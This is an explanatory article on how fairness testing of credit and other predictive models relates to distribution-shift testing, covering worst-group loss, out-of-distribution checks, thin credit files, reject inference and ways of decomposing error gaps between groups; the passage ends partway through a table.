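# Fairness Testing and Distribution Shift: Underrepresented People as Out-of-Distribution Inputs

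## What fairness tests and distribution-shift tests have in common

Fairness tests and distribution-shift tests both check predictive models, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will default or whether a patient has a disease. These models learn from past records, which pair what a lender or hospital knew about each person (the inputs, such as income or blood pressure) with what happened afterwards (the outcome). A fairness test compares a model's performance across groups of people, such as younger and older applicants. A distribution-shift test compares its performance across sources of data, such as the hospital whose records trained the model and another hospital, or last year's loans and this year's. The distribution of a dataset is how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs in it, and distribution shift is a difference in distribution between a model's training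 data and the data it is used on.

Researchers developed the two kinds of test largely separately. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022), in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, compared methods from both literatures. They treat fairness and robustness, the ability to keep performing well when the data change, as distinct concepts with two common goals. One is a small fairness gap, the difference between two groups in an error rate or other measure. The other is good worst-group performance, or performance on the group that the model serves worst.

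Fairness tests and distribution-shift tests are related because of how models learn. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization, picks the model with the smallest average loss on the training data, where loss measures how wrong a prediction is. A group that supplied 5% of the records has 5% of the weight in that average. A model can therefore fail people from a rare group for much the same reason it fails at a new hospital, because the training data contained little evidence about either. The extreme case is an out-of-distribution input, a kind of input that was absent or very rare in the training data. In lending, this might be an applicant with a thin file, which is a credit record with too little history to estimate risk precisely.

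### What can shift

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) defines several kinds of shift between groups of people. The same formulas describe shifts between hospitals or years, because the variable for a person's group can instead represent the source of the record. In the table below, X stands for the inputs, Y for the outcome and A for the group, and P(Y given X) is the probability of an outcome for people with certain inputs. The definition of subpopulation shift in the first row follows *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026).

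| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Lending example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpopulation shift | P(A), the proportions of groups | P(X, Y given A), each group's own data | A lender opens branches where recent immigrants are half of all applicants, not 5% |
| Covariate shift | P(X), which inputs occur | P(Y given X), the risk that given inputs carry | More applicants have short histories, but a short history means the same risk as before |
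| Outcome shift | P(Y given X) | P(X) | After a factory closes, people with the same files default more often |
| Label shift | P(Y), how common the outcome is | P(X given Y) | Defaults double, but defaulters' files look the way defaulters' files always did |
| Presentation shift | P(X given Y) | P(Y) | A credit bureau starts to record rent, so reliable payers' files look different while the default rate holds |

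Papers use different terms for these shifts. The survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) uses "demographic shift" for a change in group proportions and defines covariate shift as any change in the inputs, whether or not their relation to the outcome stays the same. The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A lender would reweight records by group to correct for subpopulation shift, but by outcome to correct for label shift.

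The kind of shift also depends on the model's inputs. Gardner and colleagues count subpopulation shift as a form of covariate shift, which is right in their set-up because the group is one of the inputs. Suppose instead that the lender may not use the group, and that among applicants with identical files, 10% default in the large group and 20% in the small one. When the small group makes up 5% of these applicants, their overall default rate is 10.5%. If its share grows to half, the rate rises to 15%. For this model that is an outcome shift, because the default rate for the same file has changed even though the rate within each group has not.

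### Three fairness criteria

Most formal fairness criteria concern the relation between a model's score, the true outcome and the person's group. A hypothetical lender illustrates the three main criteria. Its model scores each applicant's default risk as either 10% or 40%, and the lender rejects those scored at 40%. The high score goes to 20% of older applicants and 50% of younger applicants. The scores are accurate in both groups, because 40% of applicants with the high score would default, as would 10% of those with the low score.

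Demographic parity requires that scores do not depend on group at all. This lender violates it because it rejects 20% of older applicants and 50% of younger ones.

Separation requires that scores not depend on group among people with the same true outcome. Equalized odds is the same requirement for yes-or-no decisions. Among 100 older applicants, the lender rejects 12 of the 84 who would repay, or 14%. Among 100 younger applicants, it rejects 30 of the 75 who would repay, or 40%. Separation therefore fails too, because younger applicants who would repay are nearly three times as likely to be rejected as older ones.

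Sufficiency requires that a given score mean the same risk in every group. Here it holds exactly.

The conflict between the last two criteria has a mathematical basis. Pfohl and colleagues draw on earlier proofs that, when the outcome is more common in one group than in another, a model that fits each group well will satisfy sufficiency but violate both separation and demographic parity. Testers therefore have to choose which criterion matters for the decision at hand, and robustness research does not help them choose.

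### The worst mixture is the worst group

For accuracy, though, the two tests meet exactly. Suppose the training data come from m groups, and write P₁ to Pₘ for the distributions within them. The training distribution is then a mixture,

P = p₁P₁ + p₂P₂ + … + pₘPₘ,

where p₁ to pₘ are the groups' shares and add up to 1. Under subpopulation shift the shares change to some other values q₁ to qₘ, while the distributions within the groups stay as they were. A finished model has a fixed average loss on each group, L₁ to Lₘ, so its average loss in use is

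L(q) = q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + … + qₘLₘ.

A weighted average can never exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it, so no choice of shares makes L(q) larger than the loss of the worst-served group. One choice does reach that loss, namely the population that consists of the worst-served group alone. Hence

the maximum of L(q) over all possible shares = the largest of L₁, …, Lₘ.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, get the same result from linear programming. The loss is linear in the groups' shares of the population, so its maximum lies at a corner of the set of possible mixtures, and each corner is a population made up of a single group. The left side of the equation measures robustness, or how high the loss can go if the population changes, and the right side measures fairness, or the loss for the worst-served group. Gardner and colleagues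 accordingly describe a test on one subgroup as an extreme version of subpopulation shift.

If a lender's model has an error rate of 8% for a group that makes up 95% of the training data, and 24% for the remaining 5%, its average error is 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 24 = 8.8%, close to the majority's 8%. If the lender moves to a market where the groups are equal in size, the average rises to 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 24 = 16%, even though the model and its error rate for each group are unchanged. Someone who had tested only the average would report that the model broke in the new market, but the 16% could have been calculated in advance from each group's error rate and the new group sizes.

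In this example, the average error is 8% plus 0.16 percentage points for every percentage point of the small group's share, so a tester can easily compare a market's error with the expected value. A market where the small group makes up 20% should have an error of 11.2%. If the error is 15%, and the sample is large enough to rule out chance, something other than the proportions has shifted.

The equation covers all possible shares, which can be stricter than a shift test needs. If the lender is sure that the small group will never exceed half of its applicants, the worst-case average is 16%, and a model could pass at a limit of 20%. The people in the small group would still face 24%, so the model would fail a fairness test that applies the same limit to each group regardless of size.

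Averages on real data can hide much larger gaps than this. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image model to recognize hair colour in 162,770 photographs of celebrities and divided the photographs into four groups by hair colour and gender. The smallest group, blond men, had 1,387 photographs. Test accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group. They ran the same test on photographs of birds, with land or water backgrounds in place of gender. *ProME* (2026) still uses this set-up, where the proportions of the groups may change but the distribution within each group stays fixed.

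In *Agnostic Federated Learning*, Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) consider a model that learns from many people's phones. They imagine training data that comes mostly from expensive phones, where 70% of users are technical people, and a wider population of phones where only 5% are. Since nobody knows the future mixture of data sources, they propose training for the worst one, and they also present the result as a notion of fairness.

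They also prove that more data does not always close the gap between training for the average and training for the worst case. In their example, two sources of equal size contain the same single input, but the outcome always occurs in one source and only half the time in the other. Training on the pooled data yields a prediction of 75%, however many records there are, while a prediction of 50% would have a lower worst-case loss. Neither source is rare, but the model does badly on one of them because it gives the same prediction for two different risks. Scarce data therefore cannot fully explain poor worst-group performance.

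### A table of correspondences

The overlap extends beyond average loss. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) has a table that pairs fairness methods with methods for domain generalization, which is training on several sources of data so that a model works on a new one. Each row lists a statistic that a method either equalizes across groups or optimizes over them. The groups are data sources, or environments, in domain generalization and groups of people in fairness. The table below describes the nine rows in words.

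| Statistic | Are groups known? | Domain generalization method | Fairness method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalize average loss across groups | Yes | Risk extrapolation (REx) | CVaR fairness |
| Minimize the largest average loss of any group | Yes | Group DRO | (empty) |
| Minimize the worst average loss over a set of distributions | No | Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) | Fairness without demographics |
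| Equalize the outcome rate among people whom the model represents alike | Yes | Invariant risk minimization (IRM) | Group sufficiency |
| The same | No | Environment inference (EIIL) | Environment inference (EIIL) |
| Equalize predictions among people with the same true outcome | Yes | C-DANN, PGI | Equalized odds |
| Equalize the gap between actual and predicted outcome rates at each score | No | (empty) | Multicalibration |
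| Equalize that gap over each group as a whole | No | (empty) | Multiaccuracy |
| Equalize the error rate among people with a positive outcome | No | (empty) | Fairness gerrymandering |

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a model to minimize its loss under the worst distribution in a chosen set. Group DRO, in the second row, uses mixtures of named groups as that set, so by the equation above it minimizes the loss of the worst group. The fairness cell beside it is empty, but the method in *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) fits there. It has the same objective, since it looks for the model whose largest group error is as small as possible.

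Diana and colleagues contrast minimax fairness, which minimizes the error of the worst-off group, with equalizing errors. In the example with error rates of 8% and 24%, a lender could close the gap without helping anyone, by raising the majority's error rate to 24%. If some model has the same error rate in every group, the minimax model's error is no higher than that rate in any group, because its highest group error is no higher than any other model's. They also note that their method needs to know people's groups during training, but the finished model does not take the group as an input. This matters in credit and insurance, where using a protected attribute as an input for prediction is illegal.

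Invariant risk minimization (IRM) and group sufficiency are another related pair. IRM looks for a representation, an internal summary of the inputs, such that people with the same summary have the same outcome rate in every environment. If the summary is a single risk score and the environments are groups of people, this condition is sufficiency. A fair lender wants a score of 30% to mean a 30% risk for every group, just as a hospital wants it to mean that at every site. Creager and colleagues observe that in this case IRM's penalty term directly reduces differences between groups in the risk that a given score represents.

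C-DANN and PGI, two methods for making a model ignore its environment, resemble equalized odds because they compare cases that have the same true outcome. Among those cases, C-DANN trains the model's representations not to vary with the environment, and PGI matches the average predictions across environments. If the environments are groups of people, this means that people who would repay a loan should get similar predictions whatever their group, and likewise for people who would default. The fairness and environment methods are similar partly because early work on fair representations took its independence penalties from research on adapting models to new domains.

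The reasons for choosing a statistic still differ between the two columns. The choice depends on what future data will look like if the goal is generalization, and on what people in the situation owe each other if the goal is fairness. Although the table shows that a method can serve both purposes, it doesn't show that a result on one measures the other. *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* (Mehta, 2025) claims a stronger, quantitative equivalence between fairness violations and shift, but three of the six dataset pairs offered as evidence differ by more than the paper's own limit of three percentage points.

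### What the equation covers and what it leaves open

The equation applies to average loss, such as an error rate, for groups the tester has named, as long as the data within each group stay the same. Within those limits, the tester can use one set of measurements to answer both questions.

Comparing models only by their highest group error ignores differences in the other groups. A model with error rates of 24%, 20% and 8% in three groups would tie with one whose rates are 24%, 9% and 8%. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) breaks such ties with a stricter criterion: minimize the highest group error, then the second highest among the models that achieve this, and so on.

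An error rate also combines mistakes that affect people very differently. A lender may be wrong about 10% of applicants in each of two groups, but the mistakes in one group may be refusals of people who would have repaid, while those in the other are loans to people who default. Diana and colleagues show how to limit the rate of one kind of mistake in every group, which partly solves the problem. Sufficiency does not fit this approach because it concerns the meaning of a score, not an average of individual losses.

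A low worst-group figure also doesn't always mean the model is defective. The invented lender with two scores makes the wrong decision for 20% of older applicants and 35% of younger ones, counting both wrongful refusals and bad loans, even though its scores are exact in both groups. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data accurately reflect an unequal world. Distinguishing such cases from real failures requires a separate investigation of causes.

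The records may be unfair. If a lender gives some customers a grace period but labels others as defaulters after one missed payment, a model can predict those labels perfectly for any mix of groups and still repeat the unequal treatment. Creager and colleagues warn that much discrimination comes from choices about what to predict and how to collect the data, and that new algorithms may not be able to undo it.

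Finally, the ceiling of 24% holds only for mixtures of the tested groups. A recession that changes who defaults within the small group can push its error higher. So can a subgroup that the test didn't measure separately, whose error of 50% is hidden by its group's average just as the small group's 24% was hidden by the overall 8.8%. An applicant unlike anyone in the records doesn't belong to any mixture of the tested groups, so the group results put no limit on the error for that applicant.

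## Checking whether an applicant is out of distribution

Before measuring how well a credit model serves a rare kind of applicant, a tester can check whether the training data contain any evidence about such applicants. This is difficult because "underrepresented applicant" covers at least four conditions, which need different checks and remedies.

| Condition | Example | Check | What would help |
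|---|---|---|---|
| Few similar people in the training data | A fisherman applies to a lender whose customers were nearly all office workers | Distance to the nearest training cases | Records of more such people |
| A combination of features that never occurred | A high income with a three-month-old credit file | A distance that takes correlations into account | Records with that combination |
| A file with little information | One credit card, opened last year | Counts of missing fields, accounts and years of history | More facts about each person |
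| No recorded outcomes | New customers, whom the bank nearly always refused | Overlap between approved and refused applicants | Loans to some of them, or outcomes from other lenders |

A recent immigrant with a good salary may meet all four conditions, but the conditions can also occur separately. Millions of people have nearly empty credit files, so such a file isn't necessarily out of distribution. The training data may contain thousands of similar files and still provide no way to tell which applicants will repay.

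### Distance to the training data

The most direct check measures how far an applicant's file lies from the files in the training data. The tester standardizes every input by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and finds the distance from the new file to, say, its tenth-nearest neighbour in the training data. They then compute the same distance for past applicants held out of training, and flag any new applicant who lies farther out than 99% of them. By design, one in a hundred ordinary applicants will exceed this limit. If 12% of recent immigrants exceed it, the training data are sparse where many of their files lie.

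Looking at inputs one at a time misses unusual combinations. Suppose that income and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.8 among past borrowers. An applicant has an income 1.5 standard deviations above average and a history 1.5 standard deviations below it. Neither value is rare: if the inputs follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, about 13% of people are at least that far from the average on each. The Mahalanobis distance, which takes correlations into account, shows how rare the pair is. For two standardized inputs a and b with correlation r, its square is

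d² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²).

This applicant has d² = 22.5, which only about one person in 77,000 would reach. Someone whose income and history are both 1.5 standard deviations above average has d² = 2.5, which 29% of people would reach.

A new combination of inputs is not always a problem. Twenty yes-or-no inputs have more than a million combinations, so a lender with 100,000 records has seen fewer than a tenth of them. A model that adds the separate effects of income and history can still predict well for this applicant if neither effect depends on the other input. The lender cannot confirm this from the training data, because almost no past borrower had this combination of income and history.

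Distance checks have two weaknesses with credit data. They weight every input equally, so differences that have nothing to do with repayment can make an applicant look far from the training data. They can also fail to flag an applicant with an empty file. Modellers often fill missing fields with the average value, which puts an applicant about whom the lender knows nothing at the exact centre of the training data. The tester should count missing fields before anyone fills them in.

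### Comparing a group with everyone else

To find out whether a whole group differs from other borrowers, a tester can train a second model, called a classifier, to tell the group's files from everyone else's. The usual measure of its success is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it rates a random member of the group as more likely to belong to the group than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the classifier separates the two perfectly. AUC is also used to evaluate credit scores, where it is the chance that a random defaulter has a riskier score than a random repayer.

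The classifier also gives a result for each file. If its training data had equal numbers from both sides and its score s is accurate, then

s / (1 − s) = P(X given the group) / P(X given everyone else).

A score of 0.95 thus means that such files are 19 times as common in the group as outside it. But if the group supplied 5% of the lender's records, half of the records with such files come from other people. Those people's repayment is a guide to the group's only if the same file carries the same risk for both, and comparing inputs cannot show whether it does.

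A high AUC does not necessarily mean that predictions are poor. A single field with no bearing on repayment, such as the format of an identity number, can separate two groups perfectly, so the tester needs to check which inputs the classifier uses.

A two-sample test checks whether the difference between two sets of files is larger than chance would produce. The tester picks a measure of difference, such as the classifier's AUC on files held out of its training. Then the tester shuffles the group labels at random and repeats the procedure, perhaps 999 times. If 4 of the shuffles give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (4 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.005.

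The result depends heavily on sample size. If 50% of one group and 70% of another rent their homes, a test on 30 people from each will not find the difference significant at the usual 5% level. With 100,000 people from each, a test will easily detect a difference between 50% and 51%. A non-significant result for a rare group is therefore only weak evidence that the group does not differ.

### Files with little in them

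Thin and missing credit files are common in the United States. Kambara (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB’s credit invisibles estimate*, estimated that 2.7% of adults had no credit record in 2020. Another 9.8% had a record but no score. The record had no recent activity for 5.9% of adults and held too little information for 3.9%.

Even the number of people missing from the data is hard to measure. In 2015, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, estimated that 11% of adults had no credit record in 2010, but the corrected figure is 5.8%. The original dataset left out people whose records contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. The CFPB used the same uncorrected data when it reported that about 15% of Black and Hispanic consumers had no record, compared with 9% of White consumers.

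Newer evidence suggests that groups differ little in whether they have a credit file. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. About 91% of the population had a credit report by age 30, with little variation by race or parents' income. The differences lie in what the files contain and how well they predict repayment, so a check that only counts who is present in the data would detect almost no problem.

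### Poor fit or poor information

Blattner and Nelson (2021) measured those differences among US mortgage applicants in *How Costly is Noise?*. They combined the records of 50 million people at TransUnion, one of the three national credit bureaus, with marketing data and property records. They tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default over the two years after an application. Because credit records do not include race, they inferred it from names and addresses. They defined low-income applicants as the bottom quarter by estimated income.

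The score's AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for low-income applicants than for higher-income ones. R², which measures how closely default rates follow the score, was 18% lower for minority applicants and 16% lower for low-income applicants.

To find the cause, Blattner and Nelson split the error in a person's predicted risk into parts. In a slightly condensed form of their equation, θ is the person's true risk, X is the present credit file and X* is an ideal file with every useful fact that a lender could collect. The common model is f, a model for the person's group alone is f_g, and a group model that uses ideal files is f*_g. Then

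f(X) − θ = [f(X) − f_g(X)] + [f_g(X) − f*_g(X*)] + [f*_g(X*) − θ].

The terms in the middle cancel, so the equation always holds. Its value is that each bracket calls for a different remedy:

- Approximation error, f(X) − f_g(X), arises when a common model fits the group badly. Modellers can reduce it by training differently.
- Data error, f_g(X) − f*_g(X*), arises from what the file lacks. Reducing it takes more facts about each person.
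- Irreducible error, f*_g(X*) − θ, would remain even with the ideal file, for instance because some people's incomes are less predictable. Nothing within credit scoring can remove it.

A shortage of minority records in the training data cannot explain the accuracy gap between minority and non-minority applicants. If underrepresentation were the main problem, approximation error should be large. Blattner and Nelson tested this by training their own models on 364,979 mortgage applicants, 22.9% of them minorities. They used up to 219 credit-file variables and three methods, from simple logistic regression to large collections of decision trees. The accuracy gap barely changed when they trained a separate model for each group or reweighted the data so that both groups counted equally. When they cut the non-minority sample to the size of the minority one, accuracy for non-minority applicants did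 not fall much.

The contents of the files explained much more. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. A past default also made files less informative. The AUC was 0.82 for applicants with no history of default and 0.72 for those who had once been at least 90 days late.

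Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine groups by file thickness, mortgage history and past default, then calculated how much of the AUC gap arose because disadvantaged applicants were more often in the groups with uninformative files. This accounted for 0.025 of the 0.054 gap for minority applicants, or 46%, and for 53% of the gap for low-income applicants. These shares are approximate because a population's AUC is not a simple average of the AUCs of its groups.

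The rest of the gap was concentrated among people with no past default. Adding data on payday loans, which ordinary credit files often omit, did not shrink it. Blattner and Nelson tentatively attribute the remaining gap to irreducible error, because minority and low-income workers' earnings are more exposed to recessions. They acknowledge that other missing data, such as bank transactions, could also contribute.

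This is the strongest evidence against treating every poorly served group as out of distribution. Collecting another 10,000 thin credit files gives a lender more records with the same gaps. Reweighting gives those records more influence over the model but adds no information about the people.

However, the training sample contained roughly 84,000 minority applicants, enough to train a good model on them alone. Scarce data could still matter for a lender with only 300 recent immigrants in its records. "Minority" also combines many groups, so someone from a small one could be far from every training case without affecting these averages.

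### What the same score means for different people

A noisy score has a second effect, which AUC does not detect. Blattner and Nelson model a lender that knows how noisy a score is and combines it with what it knows about applicants in general. If the noise and people's true creditworthiness both follow normal distributions, the best estimate for a person with score s is

(h × s + h₀ × μ) / (h + h₀),

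where μ is the group's average, h is the precision of the score (1 divided by the variance of its noise) and h₀ is the precision of the group average as a guide to any one member.

Suppose two people score 650, one from a group that averages 700 and the other from a group that averages 620. If h and h₀ are equal, the best estimates are 675 and 635. If the score is four times as precise, they are 660 and 644. The noisier the score, the more the best estimate depends on the person's group, so sufficiency fails even though the scoring favours neither group. A tester who checks only AUC within each group will miss this failure, because AUC depends on the order of the scores and would not change if every score in one group were 40 points too low.

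Bakker and colleagues found large differences of this kind with a newer version of the score. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black borrowers fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next four years, compared with 47% of White and 39% of Asian borrowers. The differences were largest for people in their early to mid-twenties, whose files are usually short.

Bakker and colleagues contrast this with a later version of Blattner and Nelson's paper, which found no such bias among mortgage applicants. The populations differ because mortgage applicants are a selected part of the public. In the 2021 version, Blattner and Nelson found that default rates differed between groups at the same score, but their simulations showed that noise alone could produce this pattern when the groups' underlying risks differ. Unequal default rates at a given score are therefore not enough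 to determine whether the score is biased or only noisy.

### Newcomers with short histories

Immigrants to the United States start with a blank credit file, whatever their record abroad. Cookson, Guttman-Kenney and Mullins (2025), in *Immigration and Credit in America*, studied 18.6 million people in TransUnion's records between 2000 and 2024. They classified as immigrants the 2.1 million who had received their Social Security numbers at age 21 or later.

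Immigrants entered the credit market with credit scores 20 to 35 points higher on average than non-immigrants, and they later fell behind on payments less often. Yet their credit card limits stayed lower for up to a decade, and they were less likely to have car loans or mortgages even in their forties. Cookson and colleagues consider short credit histories a plausible cause but have not yet tested this against other explanations. Their method also leaves out immigrants without Social Security numbers and anyone who never entered the formal credit system.

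The closest earlier data, they note, are some 300,000 credit records from 2003 that the Federal Reserve used for a report to Congress. Federal Reserve economists also built a scoring model from these records to test whether any input was a proxy for race, gender or age. Removing the influence of race or gender from the estimates barely changed anyone's score. Adjusting for age, however, gave more weight to the average age of a person's accounts, which predicted repayment well but had been weakened in the model by its overlap with the person's own age. As a result, the scores of younger people fell slightly and those of older people rose.

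Making the model neutral by age also lowered the scores of recent immigrants, because a 45-year-old immigrant may have the credit history of a 20-year-old. Foreign-born borrowers already repaid better, on average, than native-born borrowers with the same score, so the adjustment moved immigrants' scores further from their actual repayment. Their credit histories from abroad might have corrected this, but no way of estimating the model could recover them.

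### New information and lenders' claims

Lenders can look for the missing information outside the credit file. *AI-BAAM* (Ng, Chu and colleagues, 2025) tested bank statements as a source for 611 small businesses that had applied for loans in Malaysia. A model using only the application form had an AUC of 0.647, and adding ten measures from six months of bank statements raised it to 0.806. The gain is large, but the validation data contained only 37 defaults, so the higher figure has a margin of error of about ±0.09. The researchers work for a company that develops such systems, and results for businesses may not carry over to consumers.

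Affirm, a lender that offers instalment loans at shop checkouts, has a new model that uses the order and timing of events in a person's credit history, according to PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026). The model reportedly approves people whom earlier versions would have declined, including some with no score from FICO, the best-known US scoring company. Affirm also says that up-to-the-minute signals give it a more complete picture of an applicant's finances, and it invites customers to link their bank accounts.

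These are the company's claims. Approving more people does not show that a model has judged them correctly; only their repayment can show that. If the order of events does help, that would be compatible with Blattner and Nelson's result. Their models used summary variables that discard part of the sequence, so the improvement would come from using more information, not from fitting the same information better.

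### Applicants whom the lender refused

A lender has the files of the people it refused but never learns whether they would have repaid. A new applicant can therefore look ordinary among all past applicants and still have no near neighbour among those with recorded outcomes. The tester should run the distance check twice, once against everyone who applied and once against those who received loans.

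An overlap check reveals the problem. The tester trains a model to use each past applicant's file to predict whether the lender approved them, then looks for kinds of applicant whose chance of approval was close to zero. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) gives an example from Lending Club, a US online lender that published its declined applications. Among 1.84 million applications from 2014, the lowest credit score among funded applications was 662, and 66% of the declined applications had lower scores. So for about a million applications, the lender had no repayment record from that year for anyone with a comparable score.

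Reject inference estimates whether refused applicants would have repaid their loans. The simplest version assumes refused applicants would have repaid at the same rate as accepted applicants with the same file. The analyst then gives each accepted applicant a weight of 1/p, where p is the estimated chance of approval, so someone with a 5% chance represents 20 applicants.

Bücker tested this on data from a German bank, reanalyzing a 2013 study that Bücker had co-written. The bank had received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. It accepted 63.4% of existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones. About 250 accepted new customers therefore had to represent all 3,872 who applied, and the largest weight on any one person was 307.

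Such weights make results unstable. A standard measure of the damage is the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which equals the number of people when all the weights are equal and shrinks when a few dominate. For the German bank it was 342, although the bank had 4,000 recorded outcomes. Leaving out new customers raised it to about 1,950, but new customers are the people whose repayment the bank most needs to estimate.

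Weighting also assumes that refused and accepted applicants with the same file are equally risky. But the bank may have acted on facts that are not in the file. Suppose it accepted 1,000 people with a certain file, of whom 4% defaulted, and refused another 1,000 with the same file. Its records would be the same whether 4% or 30% of the refused applicants would have defaulted. Without further assumptions, the default rate across all 9,780 applications could be anywhere from 1.7%, if every refused applicant would have repaid, to 61%, if none would have.

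Statisticians try to address this with a shadow variable: a characteristic that predicts repayment but played no part in the lender's decision, after accounting for the other characteristics and the person's true risk. The original German study used the number of months at the current address because it had no detectable influence on acceptance. But Bücker found that it hardly predicted repayment. Its test statistic for predicting default was 0.33, while Bücker's standard for a usable variable was 10.

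The data therefore provided almost no information about how well the bank had chosen. The original estimate was that, among people with the same file, the odds of acceptance were 939 times as high for those who would repay as for those who would default. Bücker's 95% range runs from 1.6 to about 630,000 times, and Bücker does not claim that even this range is as accurate as "95%" implies.

None of the bank's other 12 characteristics would have worked. Only the credit bureau score predicted repayment strongly enough, and the bank had relied on it in its decisions. Bücker proves that this problem is to be expected when a lender bases its decisions on a score designed to predict default. Such a score uses whatever helps predict default, so a characteristic the lender ignored would not have improved the predictions of its kind of model. The exceptions are characteristics that matter in a form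 the model cannot represent, or that predict a different outcome from the one the lender had in mind.

An analyst can still report how conclusions change with the assumption. Bücker assumed that, among existing customers with the same file, those who would repay were at most 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as those who would not. Nine of the scorecard's coefficients had looked statistically significant among accepted customers. Under this modest assumption, only the coefficient for the lowest credit bureau class was still clearly positive or negative.

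Refused applicants' repayment records on other credit can partly make up for the missing loan outcomes. Blattner and Nelson followed refused mortgage applicants through their credit cards, car loans and home-equity loans, and counted a payment at least 90 days late as a default. They found that accuracy gaps between groups tended to be smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants, so a fairness test that uses only approved loans can understate those gaps. But their method requires people to have other credit, so it is least useful for those with the thinnest credit files and can't be used for someone whom every lender has refused.

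The remaining option is to lend to some of these people. In Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021), Blattner suggests that banks approve some applicants with relatively low scores and see who repays. If a bank made loans to 300 randomly chosen applicants whom it would otherwise have refused, and 90 defaulted, it could estimate the default rate for such applicants at 30%, give or take about 5 percentage points. Those 90 defaults would cost the bank money and damage the borrowers' credit records.

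## Finding out why a model does worse on one group

If one group contains more people whose outcomes are hard to predict, even the best possible model can make more errors for that group than for another, and retraining would not remove the gap.

Suppose a lender's records sort applicants into two risk bands. In the low band 10% of people default and in the high band 40% do, whatever their group. Group A is 80% low-band, and group B is 30% low-band. The lender's model predicts whether each applicant will repay. Most people repay even in the high band, so the most accurate prediction is that everyone will, and the model's errors are the people who default:

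error in A = 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%

error in B = 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 40% = 31%

The error rate for B is nearly twice as high, but no model that sees only the bands can make fewer errors for either group. For example, predicting default for everyone in the high band would be wrong for the 60% who repay.

The gap depends on what the lender knows, so a model can be the best possible only for a particular set of inputs. Suppose the lender could use rent records to split the high band into two equal halves, in which 20% and 60% of people default. The best model would then predict default for the riskier half and be wrong about 30% of the high band instead of 40%. Errors would fall to 14% in A and 24% in B, narrowing the gap from 15 points to 10.

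### Reweighting one group to match another

The tester can check whether the bands explain the gap by reweighting B to have the same mix of bands as A. Low-band people make up 30% of B but 80% of A, so each low-band member of B counts 0.8 / 0.3 = 2.67 times, and each high-band member counts 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.29 times. B's weighted error is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%, the same as A's, so the whole gap came from the mix of bands.

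This procedure is a weighted evaluation. It conditions on the band, meaning it compares people in B only with people in A in the same band. The tester can instead condition on something else, such as all of the inputs, the true outcome or the model's score. If people who match on what the tester conditions on have the same pattern of scores and outcomes in both groups, reweighting removes the gap in error rate and in any other average that depends only on scores and outcomes.

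The weights can become very large when one group has few people of a kind that is common in the other. Even in this mild example, a sample of 1,000 people from B has an effective size of only about 457 after reweighting. Pfohl and colleagues therefore reweight the whole population to match the group:

T = (error in the group) − (error in the whole population, reweighted to the group's mix).

Each person's weight is the probability that someone like them belongs to the group, so it cannot exceed 1. If A and B are equal in size, B includes 30 of every 110 low-band people and 70 of every 90 high-band people. Weighting low-band people by 0.27 and high-band people by 0.78 raises the population's error from 23.5% to 31%, which equals B's error, and T is zero.

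Now suppose that 20% of B's low band defaults instead of 10%. B's error is then 34%, and reweighting it to A's mix lowers it to 24%, still 8 points above A's. Those 8 points are due to an outcome shift, because people with the same inputs have different risks of default in the two groups.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a method for explaining why a model's performance changes between two settings, such as hospitals or years. The method divides the change into the same two parts, but it reweights A instead of B. With B's mix of bands, A's error would be 31%, so the method attributes 15 of the 18 points to the mix and 3 to the outcome shift. Reweighting B attributes 10 to the mix and 8 to the outcome shift. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because the outcome shift affects only the low band, which is small in B and large in A. A tester should therefore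 state whose mix the comparison uses.

An average can also hide where the change occurred. The 3 points come entirely from a 10-point rise in B's low band. So an expert sets the smallest subgroup size and the smallest change worth reporting, and the method then looks for subgroups with large changes.

### What the best possible model would achieve

The variable that explains a gap depends on how the groups differ. Pfohl and colleagues describe the possibilities with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In covariate shift and outcome shift, the inputs cause the outcome, as low income can cause default. In label shift and presentation shift, the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Pfohl and colleagues assume that the groups differ because some unrecorded factor, such as exposure to pollution, is more common in one of them, not because group membership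 is a cause.

The table gives their results for the best possible predictor. For each set of inputs, this predictor outputs the true share of people with those inputs who have the outcome. "With group" means the predictor also uses the person's group as an input.

| How the groups differ | Sufficiency without group | Sufficiency with group | Separation | What explains a gap if the model does not use group |
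|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Yes | Yes | Not guaranteed | The mix of inputs |
| Outcome shift | Not guaranteed | Yes | Not guaranteed | Neither inputs nor outcomes alone |
| Label shift | Not guaranteed | Yes | Only if the model does not use group | The mix of outcomes |
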